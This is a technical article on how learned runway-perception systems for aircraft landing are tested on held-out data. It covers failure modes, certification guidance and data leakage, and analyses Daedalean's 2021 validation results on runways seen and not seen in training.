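# Held-out tests of learned runway perception for aircraft landing

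## How a camera-based landing system works and how it can fail

A vision-based landing system uses images from a forward-facing camera to estimate an aircraft's position relative to a runway, so that a pilot or autopilot can follow the right path down. The experimental systems rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters fitted to example images. Nobody can tell from those parameters how a network will respond to a runway that wasn't in the examples. Developers therefore test it on held-out data, meaning images, approaches or whole airports that they didn't use in the fitting. How much such a test proves depends on what they held out and which possible failures they counted.

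Some airliners can already land with no pilot input, but only at airports with the right ground equipment. An instrument landing system (ILS) sends two signals from radio antennas beside the runway. One, the localizer, gives the aircraft its sideways deviation from the centreline, and the other gives its vertical deviation from the descent path. Automatic landing needs the most precise grade of ILS, CAT III, which few airports can justify paying for. According to Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, a post written during an earlier Airbus demonstrator project, Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have CAT III.

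Light aircraft need safer landings. The Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied a camera-based landing system for them in a joint project. Their report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), cites European figures that put 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes in the landing phase. Satellite navigation could help, but it is open to jamming, false signals and outages, and a camera fails for different reasons. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) therefore treats vision as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or missing. All this is still research. A recent FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), uses a hypothetical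 runway-alignment system to try out a safety argument.

### The geometry of an approach

A runway can be treated as a long rectangle on flat ground, with its centreline extended several kilometres back towards the approaching aircraft. The runway threshold is the short edge that the aircraft crosses first. An approach is one descent towards the runway, from first sight of it to landing or break-off. From the side, the path is a slanting line that meets the ground near the threshold. Its angle to the horizontal is the glide slope angle, commonly about three degrees, which puts the aircraft about 105 metres up when it has two kilometres to go. From above, the aircraft should be on the extended centreline, and the lateral deviation is the angle by which it is off to one side. These two angles and the distance give the aircraft's position. Pitch, roll and heading give its orientation, and the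 six numbers together are its pose.

Each team chooses the point on the runway from which it measures the angles. Balduzzi and colleagues measure lateral deviation from a point two kilometres beyond the threshold. *LARD*, a public dataset of runway images (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), uses the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the threshold. An aircraft one kilometre short of the threshold and 100 metres to the side is 1.9 degrees off by the first convention and 4.4 degrees off by the second. Error figures from different projects therefore have to be converted to the same reference point before they can be compared.

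The operating domain is the stated range of positions, lighting, weather and runway types in which the system is meant to work. Daedalean's system was meant to work from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, at glide slope angles from 2.5 to 8 degrees and lateral deviations under 5 degrees. It also required daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility over four kilometres, and a hard runway with clear markings. Failures outside the operating domain do not count against the system, which gives developers a reason to set narrow limits.

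### From image to pose

Daedalean's system runs the usual pipeline in separate stages. A 12-megapixel camera takes six frames a second, or about 540 during a 90-second approach. A first neural network, the detector, draws a box around anything in the frame that looks like a runway. Ordinary software then links the boxes from frame to frame into a track. A box that matches no existing track starts a new one, but the software makes a track available for selection only once it has a minimum number of detections. When detections are missing, the software extrapolates the track for a while before dropping it.

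Once the pilot or the flight plan selects a runway, the software enlarges the box around it threefold, cuts out that part of the image and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network turns this crop into six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet if extended. Three are angles, including the angle between the sidelines, and the last is the distance in pixels to the threshold.

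Balduzzi and colleagues chose not to rely on the runway's corners because trees can hide a corner and a small error in locating one can cause a large error in the estimated height. Many later designs do use corners. They pass them to a solver that searches for the pose from which the corners, at their known coordinates on the ground, would appear at the detected pixels. This becomes difficult close to the runway, when the near corners move out of the image. In the Airbus paper *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) therefore use a single network to output the bounding box, the corners and five runway lines in one pass, without a separate crop. On average, 85% of the corners and 94% of the lines are in view in their training images. They measured accuracy only in the image, so it is still unknown how much the lines improve the pose estimate.

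Another approach skips the geometry and has the network output distance and deviations directly, as Airbus Acubed did. Its distance estimates on simulated images were typically within a few per cent. The angles were harder because the glide slope scale spans only 0.7 degrees either way, so an error of 0.1 degrees is large. *LARD 2.0* (2026) lists further variants, some of which also compute guidance commands from the pose.

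Where geometry does the work, the principle fits in two formulas. Take a level camera at height h above the prolonged centreline of a flat runway of width W. In the image the two sidelines meet at the horizon at an angle θ, where

tan(θ/2) = W / (2h).

The angle from the horizon down to the threshold is the glide slope angle γ, measured here from the threshold itself, and the distance d follows from

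d = h / tan γ.

The image gives θ and γ but not h, because a runway 30 metres wide seen from 105 metres up and two kilometres away has the same sidelines and threshold in the picture as one 15 metres wide seen from half the height and half the distance. The system resolves this single-camera scale ambiguity by looking up the runway width W in a database. If the database lists a 30-metre-wide runway as 33 metres wide, the system overestimates height and distance by 10% but still gets the glide slope angle right. In the 2021 flight tests in Florida, a slightly wrong width made the system underestimate distance and height on one approach.

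The first formula also explains why height is hard to estimate from far away. For a 30-metre runway, reading θ one degree too large makes the height estimate about 6 metres too low at 100 metres up, and about 21 metres too low at 200. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the sensitivity of the pose across their operating domain.

Single-frame poses are therefore noisy, and the last stage smooths them. Daedalean used a Kalman filter, which predicts the next pose from a model of the aircraft's motion and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The filter removed most of the noise in simulated approaches, but those simulations drew a new random error for every frame. A filter averages out errors that change sign from frame to frame, but it passes on errors that persist for seconds at a time, as the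 real network's did.

### What counts as a failure

The system can fail in at least five ways, and a test has to count each separately. The measures in the table follow the system-level requirements that Balduzzi and colleagues list.

| Failure | What the pilot or autopilot receives | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | No guidance, or guidance that starts late | Probability that a runway in view goes undetected for more than a set time |
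| Lock on the wrong object or runway | Guidance towards the wrong place | False tracks per flight hour |
| Lost lock | An extrapolated pose, then nothing | Share of the time after first lock that tracking covers |
| Wrong pose | A position or angle outside the required accuracy | Size of the error at each stage of the approach |
| Wrong pose reported with confidence | The same error, marked as valid | Probability that the output stays valid while the error exceeds a limit |

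The detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws around a possible runway, and the developers choose the score above which a box counts as a detection. Raising this threshold reduces false detections but makes the detector miss more real runways, so it is hard to judge a detector from only one of the two error rates.

Random false detections are a minor concern, because several would have to line up along a plausible track. Real objects that resemble a runway are a bigger problem, because the resemblance persists from frame to frame. During the Florida flights, the system briefly tracked a river crossed by two bridges, which resembled the two ends of a runway. On other approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the correct one. Matching detections against the database rules out rivers far from any airport, but not parallel runways, which are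 also in the database.

A detector's frame-by-frame score can be misleading about how often the tracker will lose lock on the runway. Suppose the detector misses one frame in ten, and the tracker gives up after five misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues compute a 1.6% chance of an interruption over a five-minute track. If the tracker waits for ten misses, the chance drops to about 1.6 in ten million. Both figures assume that misses in successive frames are independent. But glare or haze that spoils one frame will usually spoil the next, and then the second figure is far too low. Waiting longer also means relying for longer on a pose that is only extrapolated, not measured.

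A pilot can sometimes see that a pose is wrong. The six numbers from Daedalean's second network completely determine the runway's outline, so the display can draw that outline over the camera picture to show whether it fits. This checks only what the network contributed, so if the runway width in the database is wrong, the outline still fits perfectly even though the distance is wrong.

The worst case is a wrong pose with a small stated uncertainty, because the systems that use the pose then have no basis for rejecting it. A pilot monitoring the landing has a fair chance of noticing the error, but Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance in a fully autonomous landing as potentially catastrophic. To catch such errors in flight, the pipeline in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) assigns an uncertainty to each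 runway point and uses a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. A test that records only average pose error cannot show whether this kind of safeguard works.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their images into three sets. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on the training set. They then compare candidate networks on the validation set, change the design or settings, and train again. After choosing one network, they run it once on the test set, which they have not used until then.

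The data are divided because a network's error on the images it was fitted to can be made arbitrarily small even if the network is useless on new ones. E_in is the average error over the training images, and E_out is the expected error over all the images that could arise in the operating domain. The generalisation gap is E_out − E_in. A program that stored every training image with its correct answer would have an E_in of zero but could not handle the next frame from the camera. Neural networks have the capacity to do a lot of this memorising, which engineers call overfitting. Daedalean's second network combined four models of more than two million parameters each, and the project had about 200,000 annotated real images, many of them taken a fraction of a second apart.

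Statistical theory can guarantee that the gap is, with high probability, smaller than some ε, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. The guarantee requires examples drawn independently from the conditions of actual use. Hundreds of frames from one descent don't meet this requirement. Ducoffe and colleagues limited their training set to a few hundred images per runway because thousands of near-identical views would encourage overfitting. According to Airbus Acubed, a network trained on a single runway will overfit to that runway.

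The validation set loses its value as an independent test more slowly, as developers reuse it. Each time they pick the candidate that scores best on it, some of the score is luck, and after many rounds they have in effect trained on it too. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a separate quality or certification team keep the test set so that the developers never see it. Daedalean's project never annotated a test set, for reasons of time and money. Its report uses validation data instead, so its error figures come from images that the developers had already used to guide their work.

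Even so, the measured error depends heavily on whether "new" means new frames or new runways. Partway through training, Balduzzi and colleagues measured the second network's error in locating the runway threshold. The median error was 1.6 pixels on randomly held-out frames, which often had near-duplicates in the training set, and 17.3 pixels on runways that did not appear in the training set at all. The researchers concluded that the model had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on.

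## What certification guidance asks of a test set

Whether a median error of 17.3 pixels on an unseen runway is acceptable depends on what happens to the aircraft when the estimated pose is wrong. Aviation regulators expect developers to list the ways a system can fail, rate the harm each failure could cause, and show that the more harmful failures are rarer. Test results are part of the evidence that failures are rare, and much of the new guidance on machine learning concerns what makes those results credible.

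### Severity classes and target probabilities

Durand and colleagues reproduce a widely used severity scale from a recommended practice of the engineering association SAE International. Each severity class has a tolerated probability per flight hour and a development assurance level, a letter that determines how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test the item. The examples in the table come from Balduzzi and colleagues' hazard analysis for Daedalean's system.

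| Severity | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D | An autonomous aircraft loses guidance and detects the loss |
| Major | Below 10⁻⁵ | C | A pilot receives wrong guidance with no warning |
| Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ | B | An autonomous aircraft loses guidance and does not detect the loss |
| Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | A | An autonomous aircraft follows wrong guidance and does not detect the error |

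A landing system works only in the last minutes of a flight, so a failure limit per flight hour has to be converted to a limit per landing. One failure in 100,000 flight hours allows one failed landing in 100,000 if every flight lasts an hour, and one in 10,000 if every flight lasts ten hours. Durand and colleagues state their targets per approach instead. In an illustrative table, they tolerate a missed runway once in 10,000 approaches, a wrong latitude once in ten million and a wrong pitch angle once in a billion. Runway detection, the only one of these functions they give to a neural network, has by far the loosest target. They can accept this because the network does not operate the controls, and conventional software monitors and limits its output.

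Balduzzi and colleagues analysed two uses of the same system. In the advisory version, a pilot flies the landing with guidance on a cockpit display. Most failures are minor because the pilot can look out of the window and land visually, but wrong guidance that looks right and a complete loss of the system's self-monitoring are both major. Runway detection therefore gets assurance level D, while guidance and monitoring get level C. In the fully autonomous version, there is no pilot to notice a failure, so undetected wrong guidance or a loss of monitoring could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground. This raises both functions to level A.

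These ratings depend on assumptions about the rest of the operation. The advisory ratings assume daylight and good visibility because the pilot needs both to check the guidance. Several of the milder ratings for the autonomous version assume that the aircraft has another way to land. Runway detection stays at level D even in the autonomous version. That is hard to defend, because the fault tree for wrong guidance lists a lock on the wrong runway as a possible cause, and that error can begin in the detector. Balduzzi and colleagues included the autonomous version only as an example outside the project's scope, but a real applicant who kept level D would face much weaker test requirements for the detector than the possible harm warrants.

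### How conventional automatic landing is approved

Test flights alone could never demonstrate failure rates this low, so developers of conventional automatic landing systems rely mainly on simulation. They model the aircraft, its autopilot and the ILS signal, and run very large numbers of landings with varying wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and signal errors. They count how often the simulated aircraft touches down too early, too late, too hard or too far to one side. They then compare the model with the aircraft in a much smaller number of real landings. If the two agree, the developers can use the simulation to cover rare combinations of conditions that the test pilots never met.

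This works because a few measurable quantities describe the wind and the radio signal, and engineers know roughly how often each value occurs. A camera image can't be described so briefly, because it depends on the runway surface, the surrounding fields, the haze, the shadows and the lens. A simulator may get any of these wrong in a way that affects the network's output. Durand and colleagues want developers to validate any image simulator through flight tests, which carries over the old principle. But matching a few hundred real images is weaker evidence for a simulator than matching a touchdown point, because nobody knows in advance which features of the image the network uses.

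Conventional software certification also relies on traceability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, a developer links every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and their results. Reviewers can then confirm that the code meets every requirement and contains nothing extra. A neural network can't be traced this way because no requirement corresponds to any particular one of its millions of parameters. Those parameters are learned from the training data, so the new guidance extends the checks to the data.

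### The W-shaped process

The most detailed proposal came from two joint projects that Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran from 2019 to 2021. EASA called the first project's report a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for showing that a trained model will perform as intended. The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), completed the process. It carries a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and should create no expectation of approval. Daedalean had an interest in the outcome because it was developing products that would need certification.

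Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to individual components, then up the right side, testing at each level. The W-shaped process adds a second V in the middle for data and training:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the data and the network from those for the whole system.
2. They define the operating domain, then collect and annotate the training, validation and test sets.
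3. They choose the error measures, the target values and the candidate network designs.
4. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set.
5. They run the chosen model on the test set and study its errors.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They test the converted model and its connection to the surrounding software.
8. Reviewers check independently how the team used the data and whether the data fit the requirements.
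9. Engineers verify the finished item against its requirements.

Balduzzi and colleagues were the first to apply these steps to a real landing system. They had no annotated test set, so they could only do a trial run of step 5 on validation data.

**Isolation.** Developers should have access to the test set only through controlled evaluations in steps 5, 7 and 8. Cima and colleagues call the first EASA–Daedalean report's wording on this "somewhat misleading" and clarify that the repeated cycle of training and comparison must not involve the test set. A team may evaluate more than one model on it, but uncontrolled repetition would invalidate any claim about performance on new data. One safeguard, which Daedalean adopted, is to leave the test images unannotated until they are needed, so developers have no correct answers to fit a network to.

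The team also has to keep records showing that no test sample entered the training or validation set. Near-duplicate frames across sets violate the requirement that the three sets be independent, but comparing file lists would not reveal them, so the reviewer also needs to know which approach, runway and day each image came from.

Ideally, people who did not develop the model build the test set from the written requirements. This keeps the developers' habits out of the test and also checks the requirements. Suppose the operating domain includes "fairly maintained" runways, as Daedalean's did. One team might photograph only fresh markings, while another includes faded paint and patched asphalt. If the model passes on the first team's images and fails on the second's, the wording was too vague. A single team would probably never discover the ambiguity, because it would interpret the phrase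 the same way for training and testing.

The developers set the error measures and their targets before training and keep them unchanged in every experiment, so that they cannot choose a flattering measure afterwards. Reporting only a small median error, for instance, could hide large errors on one frame in fifty. The targets should also follow from what the whole system needs. For example, the filter passes on persistent errors, so the requirement on the network has to limit those separately.

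Developers usually train a model on graphics processors, but the certified aircraft may carry a different chip, so the model may have to be converted to run on it. Conversion can involve storing the parameters with fewer digits or removing some of them, and either may change the outputs. The developers therefore run the test set on the original model and again on the converted model on the flight hardware, and keep both sets of results as certification evidence. Daedalean's flight-test system used a commercial graphics processor, so its flight results don't cover this step for a production version.

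In step 8, the final independent check, reviewers confirm that nobody used the test set for repeated training, that the team accounted for any changes to the datasets, and that the data match the requirements. They also check whether the team described the operating domain correctly. If that description is incomplete, the test set will have the same omissions as the training set, so a good test score will not reveal them.

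Balduzzi and colleagues looked for such omissions by blurring small squares of the input image one at a time and measuring how far the estimated pose moved. The network mostly depended on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon, as they had hoped. On an approach to Buochs in Switzerland, however, it relied less on the corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. Those surroundings exist only at Buochs, so more test images from that airfield could not show whether the network would work elsewhere. Blurring can reveal this kind of dependence, but Balduzzi and colleagues caution that it cannot show that a model will generalise.

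### Completeness and representativeness

The guidance calls for a mix of images that is both complete and representative. A dataset is complete if it covers the whole operating domain, and representative if the conditions also occur in it as often as they will in service. Balduzzi and colleagues treat representativeness as the stronger requirement.

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose 95% of landings take place in clear air, where the system fails 1% of the time, and 5% in haze, where it fails 20% of the time. The true failure rate is

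0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

A test set with no haze gives 1%, about half the true rate. A test set split evenly between clear and hazy approaches is complete but not representative, and it gives 10.5%. Developers who know how common haze is can easily correct the second estimate by weighting the clear and hazy results accordingly. They can't correct the first this way, because it includes no hazy approaches to weight. Durand and colleagues recommend deliberately including rare and difficult cases, then weighting them by how likely they are in operation.

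Completeness is easier to measure. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 boxes, and found that about 700 contained at least one training or validation image. The empty boxes mostly corresponded to positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent far to one side of the centreline. This is a lenient measure, because a single image is enough to fill a box. The boxes also become much harder to fill as conditions are added. Including the height and direction of the sun, also in ten intervals each, would give 100,000 boxes, and the project's roughly 200,000 annotated real images would average only two per box.

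The boxes also miss features that nobody thought to list, such as an unusual pattern of fields beside the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using algorithms to find structure in large numbers of unannotated images, but the result is harder to interpret than a list of angles and weather types. The FAA has proposed a numerical indicator of whether training data cover a model's operating range. According to Durand and colleagues, the indicator was still limited to a single artificial neuron without the non-linear step that real networks depend on. EASA later funded a two-year research project on the same problem. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* gives developers a grid for selecting methods to assess completeness and representativeness, but leaves the choice to them.

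### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA has begun to turn its AI guidance into rules. EASA (2026) summarised its progress for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. In March 2024 it issued the second version of its AI concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), intended to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and to form a general framework for aviation. A second proposal is meant to apply that framework to the regulations for particular aviation domains. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

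EASA (2026) released a draft of a third version of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Daedalean's advisory version falls within the older guidance, but an aircraft that lands with nobody supervising it belongs in the new category.

EASA asks for controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and protected their datasets, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also expects evidence that the model generalises and is robust. Asking these questions about a landing system would reveal most of the weaknesses discussed above, but the questions don't include a standard for judging whether the answers are good enough.

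The industry standard is behind schedule. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together, and it will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Worked use cases and other supporting information are due in June 2027.

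The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which includes landing networks of the kind described here. The version the committee presented in 2025 also excluded anything above assurance level C. By Balduzzi and colleagues' ratings, the advisory system would qualify, but the autonomous one would qualify only if its designers added an independent monitor that lowered the level required of the network. In its slides, the committee places data quality and performance requirements at the level of the whole system and treats safety as performance against set thresholds, so the applicant's own hazard analysis would have to supply the thresholds.

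The FAA set out its principles and planned work in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. With NASA, it is also considering another route to approval for software that existing standards do not fit. This route requires a structured argument that a product has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want, correctness means that the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues first tried the method on a level D case, then on a hypothetical level A system that aligns an aircraft with the centreline after touchdown. Their argument has to connect the training and test data to specific hazards, so a high average score alone would not be enough. Their report is FAA-sponsored research and does not set FAA policy.

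### The case for process evidence, and what it leaves open

A test score no longer estimates performance in service if the developers tuned the model on the test images, left out hazy days or changed the error measure halfway through. Nobody can detect these problems from the score alone, so ruling them out requires records of the process. Aviation already relies on this kind of evidence for conventional software, where a stricter assurance level means more reviews and more independent checking.

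Some evidence suggests that the approach is workable at modest levels of risk. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite work showing that machine learning can fit existing assurance processes up to level C in selected applications, including a system that classifies runway signs. Cima and colleagues report successful trials of the W-shaped process in other aviation applications. These results show that developers can follow the process and produce the required documents, but not that the resulting systems fail less often in service.

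Durand and colleagues would still require process evidence, but less of it. They argue that an applicant needs to trace only the final model and the certification test set, much as a manufacturer qualifies hardware by testing it. The W-shaped process also requires a record of every training experiment. Their proposal greatly reduces paperwork, but it relies almost entirely on the test set. If that set is too small or too similar to the training data, little other evidence would reveal the problem.

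The main objection to the current guidance is that it doesn't specify how much data is enough. The W-shaped process, as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it, requires datasets large enough for the complexity of the model and the guarantees sought, but it sets no minimum number of images, approaches or runways. An applicant with data from five airports and another with data from five hundred could both follow every step, and a regulator could not tell from the process alone whether five airports were enough.

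A universal minimum test set size would make little sense, because an advisory display and an autonomous aircraft need very different amounts of evidence. EASA's concept paper calls for a measurable bound on the generalisation gap, which should in principle tell an applicant how much data to collect. But Christensen and colleagues, drawing on the same paper, point out that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large range of inputs. For a collision-avoidance system, they solve this by dividing its inputs into a finite grid, checking every point and storing corrections wherever the network is wrong. This is impossible for a camera, because even for a greyscale crop of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has more than 39,000 digits.

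A landing system therefore has to rely on a sample, and the guidance would be more useful if it specified what to count. Ten thousand frames could come from 20 approaches to one runway or from single passes over thousands of runways. An applicant could report the same number of test images in both cases, but only the second set would give a regulator much evidence of how the network performs on runways that weren't in its training data.

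## How recorded flight data are split

Every image in a flight recording belongs to one approach, one runway and one airport, and comes from a particular day and camera. Developers can hold out data at any of these levels. Their choice determines what a good result means, because the test can't show how well the model handles changes in anything that the test and training images share.

### Levels of separation

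| Held out | What a good result shows | What the test images still share with training |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | The network can fill in gaps between frames it has seen | Almost everything |
| Whole approaches | It can handle another descent to a familiar runway | Runway and surroundings, often the day as well |
| Runways | It can handle a runway it has not seen | Possibly the airport and its surroundings |
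| Airports | It can handle a new site | Region, climate and camera |
| Regions | It can handle different terrain and building styles | Camera, and perhaps season |
| Seasons or lighting | It can handle familiar places when they look different | Usually the runways |
| Cameras | It can handle a new lens or sensor | Usually everything else |

The right level at which to split the data depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a flying school used only three runways, it could collect training data on all of them, and held-out approaches to those runways would be a fair test. Daedalean intended its system to work on any suitable runway in its database, and most of those runways would never appear in the training data. The relevant test is then on new runways or, better, new airports. Some public datasets split their images this way.

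Holding out a runway can still leave the same strip of tarmac in both the training and test data, because aircraft can usually land on it from either end and each direction counts as a separate runway with its own number. Training images from one direction already show the surface, the width and many of the nearby buildings. Holding out the whole airport avoids this overlap.

Held-out approaches can also closely resemble training approaches. In Florida, Balduzzi and colleagues recorded more than 40 approaches in three two-hour flights, or about one every nine minutes. If developers hold out one of these, the training set probably contains another approach to the same runway under nearly the same sun and clouds. Splitting the data by day as well would remove that overlap.

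Paul and colleagues report how lighting affected five small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline after touchdown. All the images are simulated and show a single runway. Four of the networks were each trained on one condition: morning, afternoon, overcast or night. The afternoon network had an error score of 3.3 on new afternoon images, 3.3 on overcast images and 3.9 on morning images, but 68.9 on night images. If only the overcast images had been held out, lighting would have appeared to make little difference.

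The fifth network trained on all four conditions and scored 15.7 at night. Paul and colleagues take its results as a sign that it can generalise across lighting conditions, but its training data included night images. Testing on unseen lighting would require training a network on three of the conditions and testing it on the fourth.

Much research on monitoring neural networks doesn't discuss the level at which training and test data are separated. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that test data are commonly assumed to come from the same distribution as the training data. In their scheme, this distribution covers only part of the operating domain. A daylight approach to a well-marked runway that is not in the data can therefore fall within the conditions the developer promises the system will handle,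 but outside those in which anyone has measured its error.

### Why random frames leak

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model or its designers before the test. A random split of frames makes it almost unavoidable, because nearly identical frames end up in both the training and test sets. At 65 knots, a typical approach speed for a light aircraft, the aircraft moves less than six metres between frames taken a sixth of a second apart. From 1.5 kilometres away, the runway looks about 0.4% larger in the second frame, and the trees, shadows and clouds look the same.

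If developers set aside 1% of the frames at random, the chance that both immediate neighbours of a held-out frame are also held out is only one in 10,000. Nearly every held-out frame therefore has a near-duplicate in the training set, with a label that is almost correct for the held-out frame too. A network that has memorised the neighbour will score well even if it has learned nothing that works at another airport.

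Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds on average, or 18 frames. If haze or an odd shadow makes a held-out frame hard, the frames around it are usually hard too, and a random split puts some of them in the training set. Discarding a few seconds of video around each held-out frame would help only a little, because the same hills appear behind the runway throughout the approach and on every later one.

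A randomly chosen set can still reveal severe overfitting. If the network did much worse on this set than on the training images, it would be failing even on near-copies of them. Balduzzi and colleagues included such a set and expected its scores to be very close to the training scores.

### The 2021 datasets and their results

The project's 200,000-odd annotated real images came from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and the team added more than 30,000 synthetic ones. If the annotators labelled every frame, the real images cover about 370 approaches. About 85% of the images went into the training set. Random changes in brightness, contrast, rotation, cropping and viewpoint then turned these into about 100 million training examples, without adding any new runways.

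Balduzzi and colleagues kept six validation sets of about 2,000 images each, none of them altered in this way. One set contained random real frames, and another contained random synthetic frames. Three contained whole approaches to runways that also appeared in the training set, at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida. The last contained approaches to runways that the team had left out of training. The team did not hold out a region or a camera for any of the sets, and it deliberately collected its data with the same cameras that the flight system would use.

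The table gives results for two of the network's six outputs, partway through training. The threshold distance is the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the runway threshold. The sideline angle is the angle between the runway's two long edges. For each, the table lists the median error, the 95th-percentile error (which one frame in twenty exceeds) and the share of errors within the network's predicted standard deviation. That share should be about 68% if the errors are normally distributed and the predicted standard deviations are accurate.

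| Validation set | Threshold distance: median | 95th percentile | Within reported deviation | Sideline angle: median | 95th percentile | Within reported deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real frames | 1.6 px | 18.3 px | 76% | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| Random synthetic frames | 0.8 px | 7.1 px | 87% | 0.1° | 1.0° | 87% |
| Excluded approaches, Buochs | 1.1 px | 31.9 px | 80% | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
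| Excluded approaches, Florida | 1.8 px | 12.9 px | 63% | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| Excluded approaches, Brno | 5.8 px | 51.6 px | 28% | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Excluded runways | 17.3 px | 312.5 px | 27% | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

On excluded runways, the 95th-percentile threshold error is 17 times as large as on random real frames. The angle errors increase by a smaller factor, but they matter more for height. For a level camera 100 metres above the ground and a runway 30 metres wide, an error of 1.8 degrees in the sideline angle gives a height estimate of 90 or 112 metres, depending on the direction of the error. An error of 6.6 degrees gives 72 or 164 metres. These estimates are from single frames, before the filter smooths them.

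The network's reported uncertainty also grew far less than its errors on excluded runways. On random frames, 76% of the threshold errors fell within the reported standard deviation, slightly more than expected, so the reported uncertainty was a little too large. On excluded runways, only 27% of the errors fell within it.

Much of the threshold error probably comes from misplacing the vanishing point rather than the threshold. On excluded runways, the median error in the vanishing point's vertical position was 16.8 pixels, almost the same as the error in the threshold distance. Because no paint marks the vanishing point, the network has to infer it from the direction of the sidelines, the horizon and whatever else is in view. It could easily come to rely on scenery from its training images.

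Balduzzi and colleagues inferred that the network had memorised aspects of its training runways because its errors on the excluded runways were more widely spread and no longer centred on zero. They proposed collecting data on more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more aggressively. They thought the network generalised well to new images of familiar runways but needed further development for unseen ones.

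The Brno results don't fit the first half of that conclusion. The training set included other approaches to this runway, yet the network's uncertainty was almost as badly calibrated there as on runways it had never seen. The problem was mainly in the vertical direction. The reported deviation covered 89% of errors in the vanishing point's horizontal position but only 23% of errors in its vertical position. A hilly horizon or a consistent labelling error could produce this pattern. In their written comparison of the sets, Balduzzi and colleagues attribute slightly larger systematic errors at Buochs to the airfield's unusual approach pattern, but they don't mention Brno.

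The 95th-percentile threshold errors for the three sets of excluded approaches also vary widely, from 12.9 to 51.6 pixels, compared with 18.3 for the random frames. The Florida set has a lower error than the random frames, even though the training data contain frames much more similar to the random ones. The Florida set may be easier because it covers one runway, while the random frames come from many sites and conditions, so this result doesn't show that leakage is harmless. A set of 2,000 images covers only about four approaches, so one difficult approach can change its score considerably.

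The excluded runways may also have been harder than the others, so the network might have done badly on them even with some training there. Developers could distinguish this explanation from memorisation by training the network 14 times, leaving out a different airport each time, and comparing its error at each airport with and without local training data. This would require 14 times as much computing but no extra flights.

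### The missing test set

All the figures in the table are validation results because the project did not collect or annotate a test set. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this to time, money and the system still being in its design phase. They expected the validation data to give a reasonable estimate of performance on new data.

The main obstacle was probably the expense of flying to enough new runways to make the test worthwhile. Annotation was probably a smaller one, since a trained annotator needed about 20 seconds per frame and could have finished a set of 2,000 images in about 11 hours.

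The project's simplified account of training its runway detector shows how validation results become optimistic when developers look at them before each change. The first network did well on the training images, but its validation results got worse. After seeing this, the developers made the network smaller and altered the training images more heavily, but the network then fitted both sets poorly. They looked at the validation results again and changed how fast the network learned, which narrowed the gap but missed the target. After another look, they made further changes of both kinds, and the network reached the target on the validation images.

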